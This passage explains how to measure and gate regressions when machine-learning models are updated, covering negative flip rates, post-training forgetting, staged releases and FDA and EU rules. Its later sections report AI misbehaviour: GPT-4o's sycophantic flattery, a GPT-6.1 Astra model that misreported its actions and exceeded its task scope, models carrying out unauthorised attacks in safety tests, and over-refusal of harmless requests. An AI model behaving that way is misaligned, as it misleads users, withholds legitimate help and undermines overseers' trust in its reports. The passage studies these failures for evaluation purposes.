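Dutta and colleagues attribute the stable accuracy after compression to differences in the top margin, the gap in probability between the two best options. Models usually have a smaller top margin on questions they get wrong, so compression changes those answers more easily. This offsets the fact that a wrong answer can become right in only one way, while a right answer can go wrong in several. On MMLU, a 4-bit version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

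If the original model had answered 60% of questions correctly, it would lose 3.0 points from correct answers becoming wrong. Questions where a wrong answer changed to a different option would make up 5.3% of the total. If a third of these new answers were right, as expected from a random choice among the other three options, the model would regain 1.8 points. Dutta and colleagues note that the share is typically higher because the remaining options aren't equally likely. But even a third would leave a net loss of 1.2 points, which many teams would call negligible.

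The number of bits is a poor predictor of compatibility. Yi-34b, another language model, lost 1.6% of its right answers on MMLU under one 8-bit scheme and 36.4% under another. The second scheme also changed 55.2% of the wrong answers. Even if all of those had become right, accuracy would have fallen if it had started above about 60%.

Dutta and colleagues also tested the models in two-turn conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found that those with many flips gave noticeably worse replies. They recommend reporting flips together with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

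$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The two measures ranked compressed models almost identically on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The divergence doesn't require right answers, so a team can calculate it on unlabelled real requests.

### GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known result from Chen, Zaharia and Zou's study is that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. They gave the model 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and told it to reason step by step about whether each was prime. The June version skipped the reasoning, which shortened the average reply from 638 characters to 4, and almost always answered that the number was composite. Over the same months, the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

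The paper reports that 99.7% of the answers were "composite", but the two components it gives, 49.9% and 48.8%, add up to 98.7%. Either way, the June version scored barely higher than the 50% that a program would get by always answering "composite".

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the paper's first version, which had tested only prime numbers, that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but not its ability. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The March version listed the divisions it needed to check but didn't seem to carry them out, and the June version gave only its answer. They interpreted the apparent collapse in mathematical ability as a change in the model's default guess.

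The revised paper added 500 composite numbers, and the March version still scored 84.0% overall. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's result because they used only products of two primes with no factor below 30. The revised paper drew its composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where only about 5% of composites are of that kind. Most of the others have a small factor, and the March version could identify at least some of those as composite, for instance when the number was even. It therefore had a useful behaviour that the June version didn't show with the same prompt, but this isn't evidence that the June version had lost the ability.

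The distinction matters to a developer who can rewrite the prompt, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the effect on software already in use is the same. James Zou, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

A less famous result is more representative of an ordinary update. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. By the identity for accuracy changes, the NFR was between 4.2% and 8.2%, depending on how many of the changes were from one wrong answer to another.

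### Detecting a silent change

A user who gets no notice of updates can look for them by asking the same questions repeatedly. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with ChatGPT every month and every day, using questions from 21 benchmarks. A basic test has four steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and save the model's answers.
2. Ask the same prompts again at once, to measure how often answers change without an update.
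3. Repeat the prompts at regular intervals, with the same settings.
4. Investigate when more answers differ from the saved ones than chance would explain.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the answers that the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 gave to opinion questions. This comparison doesn't require an answer key. The two versions gave different answers to 27% of the questions, far more than the variation between two runs of the same version, which was 2.8% for March and 7.0% for June.

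A small set of prompts is enough to detect a change this large. With 50 prompts and a floor of 7%, nine or more answers would change by chance on about 0.7% of days, so a daily test with a threshold of nine would raise a false alarm every four or five months. If the true rate rose to 27%, the test would raise the alarm on more than nine days in ten. Detecting a rise from 7% to only 9% four times out of five would take about 1,100 prompts, even if the user accepted a false alarm in 5% of tests.

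Prompts with very stable answers produce fewer flips when the model has not changed, but the model probably favours those answers by a wide margin, so they will be the last to change after an update. A mixture of stable and borderline prompts is safer. If the service provides token probabilities, comparing them can reveal a shift before any answer flips. Reply length can also reveal a change, as in the fall from 638 characters to 4.

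An alarm shows only that something has changed. To find out whether the change is harmful, the user has to run a regression set with known answers and check which answers flipped.

### What post-training makes a model forget

Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions, reason or write code, a stage called post-training. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues counted the answers that changed from right to wrong during post-training. They argue that averages are especially misleading for knowledge, because learning the name of one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Their study covered nearly 30 combinations of model and training, and used 12 benchmarks divided into almost 100 subjects.

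Forgetting was milder than earlier work on catastrophic forgetting would suggest, but it was uneven:

- Further training on code or mathematics caused low to moderate losses across most subjects, with few gains elsewhere.
- Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, caused larger losses in culture and general knowledge but substantial gains in mathematics.
- Training a base model to reason caused similar losses and larger gains, especially in mathematics and logic.
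- Training an instruction-tuned model to reason changed little when the dataset was small. With large datasets, no single factor explained the results.

Larger models generally forgot less. Averaging the weights from before and after training didn't reliably help, although the same idea had reduced flips in Schumann and colleagues' text classifiers. Harmon and colleagues suspect that their models had moved too far apart, which would fit the earlier finding that averaging works only between networks that stay close.

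Some of the apparent forgetting came from answers in the wrong format. One group of models trained on code answered with a number when the question asked for the letter of an option, and others put the answer inside a Python program. The models may have retained the knowledge, but the grader could not detect it in their answers.

Harmon and colleagues also subtract flips that could come from guessing. With $k$ options and accuracies $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$, they estimate these as

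$$\frac{1-a_{\text{old}}}{k-1} \times (1-a_{\text{new}}).$$

The first factor is the share of questions that the old model got right by luck, and the second is the new model's error rate. This correction is too small if the guesses are independent. In the earlier example, two models that guessed on the same fifth of a set of four-option questions had an average NFR of 3.75%. Both models are 85% accurate, so the formula subtracts only 5% × 15%, or 0.75%, even though a model that guesses again on the lucky questions will be wrong 75% of the time. Models that tend to repeat their guesses would produce fewer chance flips, so the true correction lies between 0.75% and 3.75%.

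### Does distance from the starting model predict forgetting?

Two common kinds of post-training cause very different amounts of forgetting. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, often written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. The table shows the gain on the training task and, after the slash, the average drop on other tasks, both in percentage points, with a negative drop meaning an improvement.

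| Task trained for | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement | Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuning | Qwen 2.5 7B, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Since the NFR can't be smaller than the drop in accuracy, fine-tuning Llama on general knowledge must have caused an average NFR of at least 38.5% on the other tasks. The near-zero drops after reinforcement learning are less informative, because negative and positive flips could have cancelled out.

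Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the same contrast in *RL's Razor*. To explain it, they claim that the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. If so, a team could estimate forgetting without testing every old ability.

Their clearest evidence comes from a small network that learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so the network could succeed in many ways. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned to classify earlier. A curve based on the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. When they constructed correct labels that kept the divergence as small as possible, supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused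 even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

An example shows why reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and both B and C are right. Keeping only its correct answers gives B 75% and C 25%. The divergence of this distribution from the original is $\log(1/0.4)$, or 0.92. If a teacher's examples all give C as the answer, the divergence is $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.30. Both distributions solve the task, but training on the teacher's examples pulls the model further from its starting point.

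Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning finds the successful model with the smallest divergence. The proof measures divergence from the new model to the old one, but their forgetting law measures it from the old to the new. The two aren't interchangeable in general, although in the digit experiment the proof's direction accounted for 93% of the variation, nearly as much as the law's.

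The evidence from language models is weaker. In experiments with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, the curve accounted for 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noisy estimates and say the behaviour of the largest models is unknown.

Chen, Razin and colleagues agree with Shenfeld and colleagues that learning from the model's own current answers protects old abilities, but report that the link between forgetting and divergence "does not always hold in our setting". They also found that removing the penalty often used to keep a model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning barely changed forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. This result doesn't contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, who also used no such penalty and expect the model to stay close without one.

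Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the divergence account. They fine-tuned models on the starting model's own correct answers, which should be the target closest to the starting model, yet the models forgot a lot. A possible explanation is that a model trained repeatedly on a limited set of answers overshoots the target and ends up far from the starting model. In that case, one could still predict the forgetting from the trained model's divergence, but not from that of its training data. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data largely solved the problem, and takes less computation than full reinforcement learning.

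The divergence currently looks useful for choosing between training runs but too unreliable for approving a release. Both studies also measured forgetting by average accuracy, so neither shows that a small divergence means few negative flips.

### Forecasting which examples a model will forget

A divergence is one number for the whole model, whereas *What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) considers individual examples. When a team fine-tunes a language model to correct its error on an input $x_i$, a second model predicts whether the correction will make the language model forget an earlier example $x_j$. The team could instead run the updated model on every earlier example, but this takes a lot of computation as the corrections accumulate. With 1,000 corrections and 100,000 earlier examples, there are 100 million pairs to check.

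Even an imperfect forecast could save work. Suppose a correction makes the model forget 100 of 10,000 earlier examples, and the forecast identifies 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. The team would then test 585 examples instead of 10,000. The model would have forgotten only about 15% of those, so the forecast is suitable for choosing what to test or include in further training, but not for counting flips. Sheng and Lu did not find one signal that works across tasks, which is a reason to check such a forecast separately on each kind of task.

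### Lost refusals and new ones

Chen, Razin and colleagues note that fine-tuning also often erodes a model's safety behaviour, such as its refusal of harmful requests. They cite a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, according to whose title this can happen even when the users doing the fine-tuning don't intend it. The interference described earlier is a likely reason. A harmless dataset in which the assistant always complies contains no examples of refusal, so training on it doesn't restore that behaviour if changes to the shared weights weaken it.

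A more recent comparison of training methods by Chen, Razin and colleagues suggests that the choice of method matters for safety too. The tasks they didn't train for included two safety benchmarks. Fine-tuning Llama on arithmetic puzzles lowered average performance on the untrained tasks by 36.4 points, while reinforcement learning didn't lower it. These averages combine safety with mathematics and other abilities, so they don't show how many refusals the model lost. A team that fine-tunes a model for any purpose should therefore test refusals separately.

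Refusals can also flip in the other direction, when the new model refuses a harmless request that the old one answered and the user loses something that worked. Researchers call this over-refusal. A test set made only of harmful requests can't detect it, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The team should also test harmless requests, including some that resemble harmful ones, and report the negative flips for each set.

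Comparing the two sets also helps show what went wrong. If the update only made the model more cautious, negative flips on harmless requests should come with positive flips on harmful ones. If it damaged the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, both sets should show negative flips.

The 2023 figures for GPT-4 fit a general move towards caution. It directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and its response rate on opinion surveys fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. GPT-3.5 answered slightly more of the sensitive questions in June, 8% compared with 2% in March, but this is weak evidence of a real change. If six refusals became answers and no answers became refusals, McNemar's exact test gives a $p$-value of 0.03. If seven refusals became answers and one answer became a refusal, the $p$-value is 0.07.

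Whether GPT-4's new refusals to answer opinion questions count as a regression depends on the policy used to score them. A provider that doesn't want its model to express opinions would count them as corrections, while a researcher who used the model to simulate survey answers would count them as failures. As with the bank that changed its definition of fraud, the team has to score both versions under the same policy before counting flips.

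## Deciding on release and watching the deployed model

A team that finds 300 negative flips and a two-point gain in accuracy can make a case for either model, and people who have spent months on the new one will tend to find its flips acceptable. It is safer to agree on the conditions for release before anyone sees the results. A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the test inputs, the slices and the limits, and write them down.
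2. Require a minimum gain in overall accuracy, so that users don't face new failures in return for nothing.
3. Cap the negative flip rate (NFR) on all inputs, and set a much lower cap on slices where a failure is dangerous.
4. Have someone read every severe flip.
5. Run the new model silently beside the old one on live requests.
6. Release it in stages, with a rule for stopping.
7. Keep the old model ready to take over again.

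If the update has another purpose, such as lower running costs, that benefit can replace the gain in accuracy in step 2.

The noise floor can guide the choice of overall cap. In the 10,000-input example, a retrained copy of the old model caused 220 negative flips, or 2.2%, so a 2% cap would rule out even a plain retraining. A team that wants a cap that low needs one of the training methods that preserve old decisions. For a dangerous slice, the cap should depend on how much harm a failure does, using the cost weights described earlier.

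### A decision on 600 cases

Suppose the 10,000 inputs are hospital scans, and the team has separately collected 600 scans of a dangerous condition that the old model got right. The new model gets two of the 600 wrong. The table compares the results with limits the team set in advance, the last of which is a share of the cases the old model got right. The team judges the new model by the one-sided 95% confidence bounds because the old model can stay in service while the evidence is inconclusive.

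| Condition | Limit | Observed | 95% bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | at least 1 point | 2.0 points | at least 1.5 points | pass |
| NFR, all inputs | at most 3.5% | 3.0% | at most 3.3% | pass |
| Flips, dangerous slice | at most 0.5% | 0.33% | at most 1.05% | fail |

The bound in the last row is the flip rate $p$ at which two or fewer flips would have only a 5% chance:

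$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{600}{k} p^k (1-p)^{600-k} = 0.05.$$

The observed rate is below the limit, but a model with a true rate of 1%, twice the limit, would still show a rate this low about 6% of the time. The team should therefore reject the new model for now.

The test was also hard to pass with only 600 cases, because by the rule of three it meets the 0.5% limit only if there are no flips. Even a model with a true flip rate of 0.1% would pass only 55% of the time. With 1,260 cases, the team could allow two flips, and the same model would pass 87% of the time. If the hospital has ten slices of this size and the model must pass on all of them, its chance of release falls to about one in four, assuming independent results. A team should therefore work out how many cases it needs before it sets a limit.

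A team can't simply add test cases after a model fails. Suppose the team passes any model with no negative flips in 600 cases, and otherwise adds 660 more cases and allows two flips in total. A model with a true flip rate of exactly 0.5% would then pass about 8% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets two chances. Group sequential tests, which medical researchers use to check a trial's results before it ends, keep the total risk at 5% by setting a stricter threshold for each look.

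Someone should also read the two flipped scans. If one is mislabelled, the bound is still 0.79%, so the model still fails. In other cases, the hospital may reject a model that meets every limit after reading its flips, for instance if the only one is a missed tumour so large that any radiologist would see it. If software can identify scans in the slice before the model runs, the hospital could also keep sending those scans to the old model and release the new one for the rest.

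### Running the new model silently

In a silent run, also called a shadow deployment, the new model receives a copy of each live request and the team stores its answers without showing them to users. This tests the model on the inputs it will face, including kinds that nobody thought to put in the regression set.

Live requests usually come without right answers, but the team can still measure churn, the rate at which the two versions disagree. Every negative flip is a disagreement, so the NFR can't exceed the churn. If the models differ on 0.4% of requests from one hospital ward, the NFR there is at most 0.4%. The team can't tell from a high churn which model is right, but can use it to choose which requests to check.

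Labelling a random sample of the disagreements gives an estimate of the NFR. Suppose the models differ on 11% of requests, and people label 400 of these and find 108 negative flips, or 27%. The estimated NFR is 0.11 × 27%, or 3.0%, with a 95% interval from about 2.5% to 3.4%. If they had labelled 400 requests drawn at random from all requests, they would have found about 12 flips, and the interval would have been wider, from 1.7% to 5.2%.

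Disagreement can't reveal mistakes that both versions make. Sometimes the right answer never becomes known, because the system's output changes what happens next. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, give the example of a blood test for cancer whose result is likely to affect what patients and doctors do.

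Silent runs are less useful for conversations because, after the first reply, the user is responding to what the old model wrote. The new model's later answers therefore continue a conversation that it would not have produced. The team also can't learn how people react to the new model until some of them use it.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, perhaps 1% of users get the new model first, then 10%, then everyone. Each user should stay on one version during a stage, since someone who switches between versions may see answers change back and forth.

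The length of each stage depends on the rarest failure the team wants to catch. To have a 95% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests, a stage needs about 30,000 requests. A service with a million requests a day gets that many from 1% of its users in three days. The stage should also last long enough for someone to notice the failure, which can take weeks for the system that predicts returns to hospital.

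The stopping rule should specify which measurements trigger a return to the old model and who can order it. Keeping the old model ready means keeping its prompts, decision thresholds and data formats as well as its weights, and making sure that other software still accepts its output. Going back is also an update, with the flips reversed. In the 10,000-input example, it would restore 300 right answers and lose 500, and people who had begun to rely on those 500 would see new failures.

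### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when an important measurement is missing. GPT-4o was a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. After the update, the model became sycophantic, flattering users, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release the update. Tests of mathematics, coding and general behaviour mostly looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to some users and compares their reactions with those of others. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions,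 and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it measured users' approval partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just added the same kind of rating to the model's training. If users tend to reward agreement, the training would make the model more agreeable, and that would improve its A/B test results.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. Developers therefore need to compare the combined model with its predecessor, even if they have tested each change separately. A regression set would have helped only if it contained conversations in which the right reply was to disagree with the user, since the NFR on mathematics and coding could have been zero despite the problem.

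OpenAI also released the update too quickly for its monitoring to catch the problem in time. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched the results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. If the first stage of the release had lasted until Sunday, most users would never have received the update.

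OpenAI said it would let behaviour problems block future releases, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to describe known limitations when it announced small updates.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The model did not always report its actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond its assigned task.

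The evidence therefore included a comparison with the predecessor, but that comparison may not have decided the matter. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users about its work. That describes a fixed standard, which a model can miss whether or not its predecessor met it. The press reports don't name the two evaluations or give the number of tasks that the new model failed but its predecessor passed.

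The update also brought improvements. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less likely to stop before finishing a task. The two changes may be connected, because a model that keeps working despite obstacles has more chances to exceed its permissions. Jain said the right balance was difficult to find. Averaging the scores for task completion and for staying within permissions could have hidden the regression.

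A fixed standard is necessary because the previous model may itself be poor. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether OpenAI's models would carry out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that they did so in 0% of runs for GPT-5.5 (on a smaller set of tests), 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The tests left out OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the models may have suspected that they were in a simulation. Still, if a new model only had to be no worse than the last, a successor to GPT-6 Astra could pass with a rate of 29%.

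### How repeated updates add up

Small losses can accumulate over several updates. An input that the first model got right and the third gets wrong must have flipped negatively at one of the two updates between them. The share of inputs lost since the first model therefore can't exceed the sum of the NFRs of the updates since then. With four updates a year, each with an NFR of 3%, that limit is 12% after one year.

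The actual loss is often much smaller, because later updates repair some earlier flips. In the chain of three ResNets described earlier, the NFR from the first model to the last was about the same as for a single step. But users still experience each new failure as it happens, so a team should report both the sum over the year and the comparison with the version from a year ago.

The chance of a mistaken approval also grows with the number of candidates tested. Suppose a team tests 20 candidates, each with a true flip rate of exactly 0.5% on the dangerous slice. Each has about a 5% chance of showing no flips in 600 cases. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass by luck and the team will release it.

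Reusing the same regression set makes this worse. Once developers have seen which cases flip, they may add similar cases to the training data or choose settings that happen to fix those cases. The new model then passes on the 600 known scans but may do no better on others. The usual remedy is to keep two sets, an open one that developers can use as often as they like and a sealed one that a separate group runs only on the final candidate. Any sealed case the developers learn about moves to the open set, and the separate group adds new cases from recent traffic to the sealed set.

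### Approval policies for a series of updates

Feng and colleagues studied this problem for medical software. They imagined a manufacturer that keeps proposing new versions and an automatic policy that approves or rejects each one. The policy compares versions on sensitivity, the share of ill patients they detect, and specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear. An update is acceptable if it is better on at least one of these measures and no more than a set margin worse on the other.

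A series of updates can produce a worse model even if each one is acceptable. For example, a device might start at 80% on both measures, with a margin of 5 points.

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Compared with the version before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.00% | 80.00% | – |
| 2 | 77.50% | 81.25% | acceptable |
| 3 | 78.75% | 78.75% | acceptable |

Version 3 is worse than version 1 on both measures, although each update met the rule. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can occur when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved.

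Feng and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of proposals that followed this pattern. The first model had 78.7% specificity and 78.8% sensitivity. A policy that compared each candidate only with the last approved version ended at 71.9% specificity and 71.5% sensitivity. Their policy, aACP-BAC, ended at 78.1% specificity and 77.8% sensitivity.

aACP-BAC requires a candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It tests against the oldest first and stops at the first failure. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time, set at 0.2 in the simulations. Testing a candidate uses up part of this allowance, which becomes available again once the test has left the window.

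Comparing every candidate only with the original model doesn't solve the problem either. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternately got worse and better. After the early improvements, this policy approved almost any candidate, because even a much worse version beat the original. It ended at 74.9% on both measures, compared with 79.9% for aACP-BAC.

Cautious approval policies delay good updates. When the simulated manufacturer retrained its model on a growing dataset, all the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 92.2% for a policy that approved everything and 82.5% for aACP-BAC, so a hospital would miss more patients under aACP-BAC.

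The guarantee also depends on a stable population. In a simulation where the better of two models kept changing, aACP-BAC averaged 68.7% on both measures, while keeping the first model would have given about 71%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies policies meant to limit errors even when the data shift. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

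None of these tests counts flips, so a team could add a limit on negative flips to its definition of an acceptable update and check the new model for flips against each earlier version still in use.

### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a medical device. Without an approved plan, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan for a device with AI should contain: the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. FDA issued the current version in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but FDA's power to approve such plans comes from a 2022 law.

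The 2024 text recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the last modified version. The plan should name the performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. If the change itself causes a failure to meet the criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not make the change. Developers should not have access to the final test data. The manufacturer should also tell users about differences in performance.

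Feng and colleagues' results support the double comparison, but it can still miss a gradual decline. Suppose the original device detects 75% of cases, a later version detects 85%, and each update is allowed to lose up to two points relative to the version before it. Five more updates could bring the rate back down to 75%, and each would pass because it was within two points of its predecessor and no worse than the original. A manufacturer can prevent this by also comparing each update with the best earlier version.

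The FDA's recommendations on performance evaluation concern measures calculated over a test population. They don't include a case-by-case comparison with the old version, so a device could meet them despite many negative flips. A manufacturer can still include a limit on the negative flip rate in its acceptance criteria, and should do so for a device that doctors have learned to trust on certain patients.

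### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for AI systems it classes as high-risk, to check that they meet the Act's requirements. *Article 43.4*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn in use, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the first assessment.

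Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a changed system counts as new if the change may affect its compliance with the EU AI Act or if its intended purpose changes. The recital describes continued learning as automatic adaptation, so it is somewhat unclear how it applies to the most common kind of update, in which a team retrains a model offline and replaces the old one by hand. The FDA's plans explicitly cover both automatic and manual changes. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a group of companies preparing for the Act also complains that the Act's definition of a substantial modification is vague.

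These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The provisions on modification concern whether the provider planned the change and whether the system still complies. They do not require a comparison of the new version with the old one, either case by case or on average. An update could therefore stay within a pre-determined range of accuracy, need no new assessment, and still cause hundreds of negative flips. A provider that wants to limit these flips has to specify the limit in its own plan, along with the old version and the test cases it will use for the comparison.
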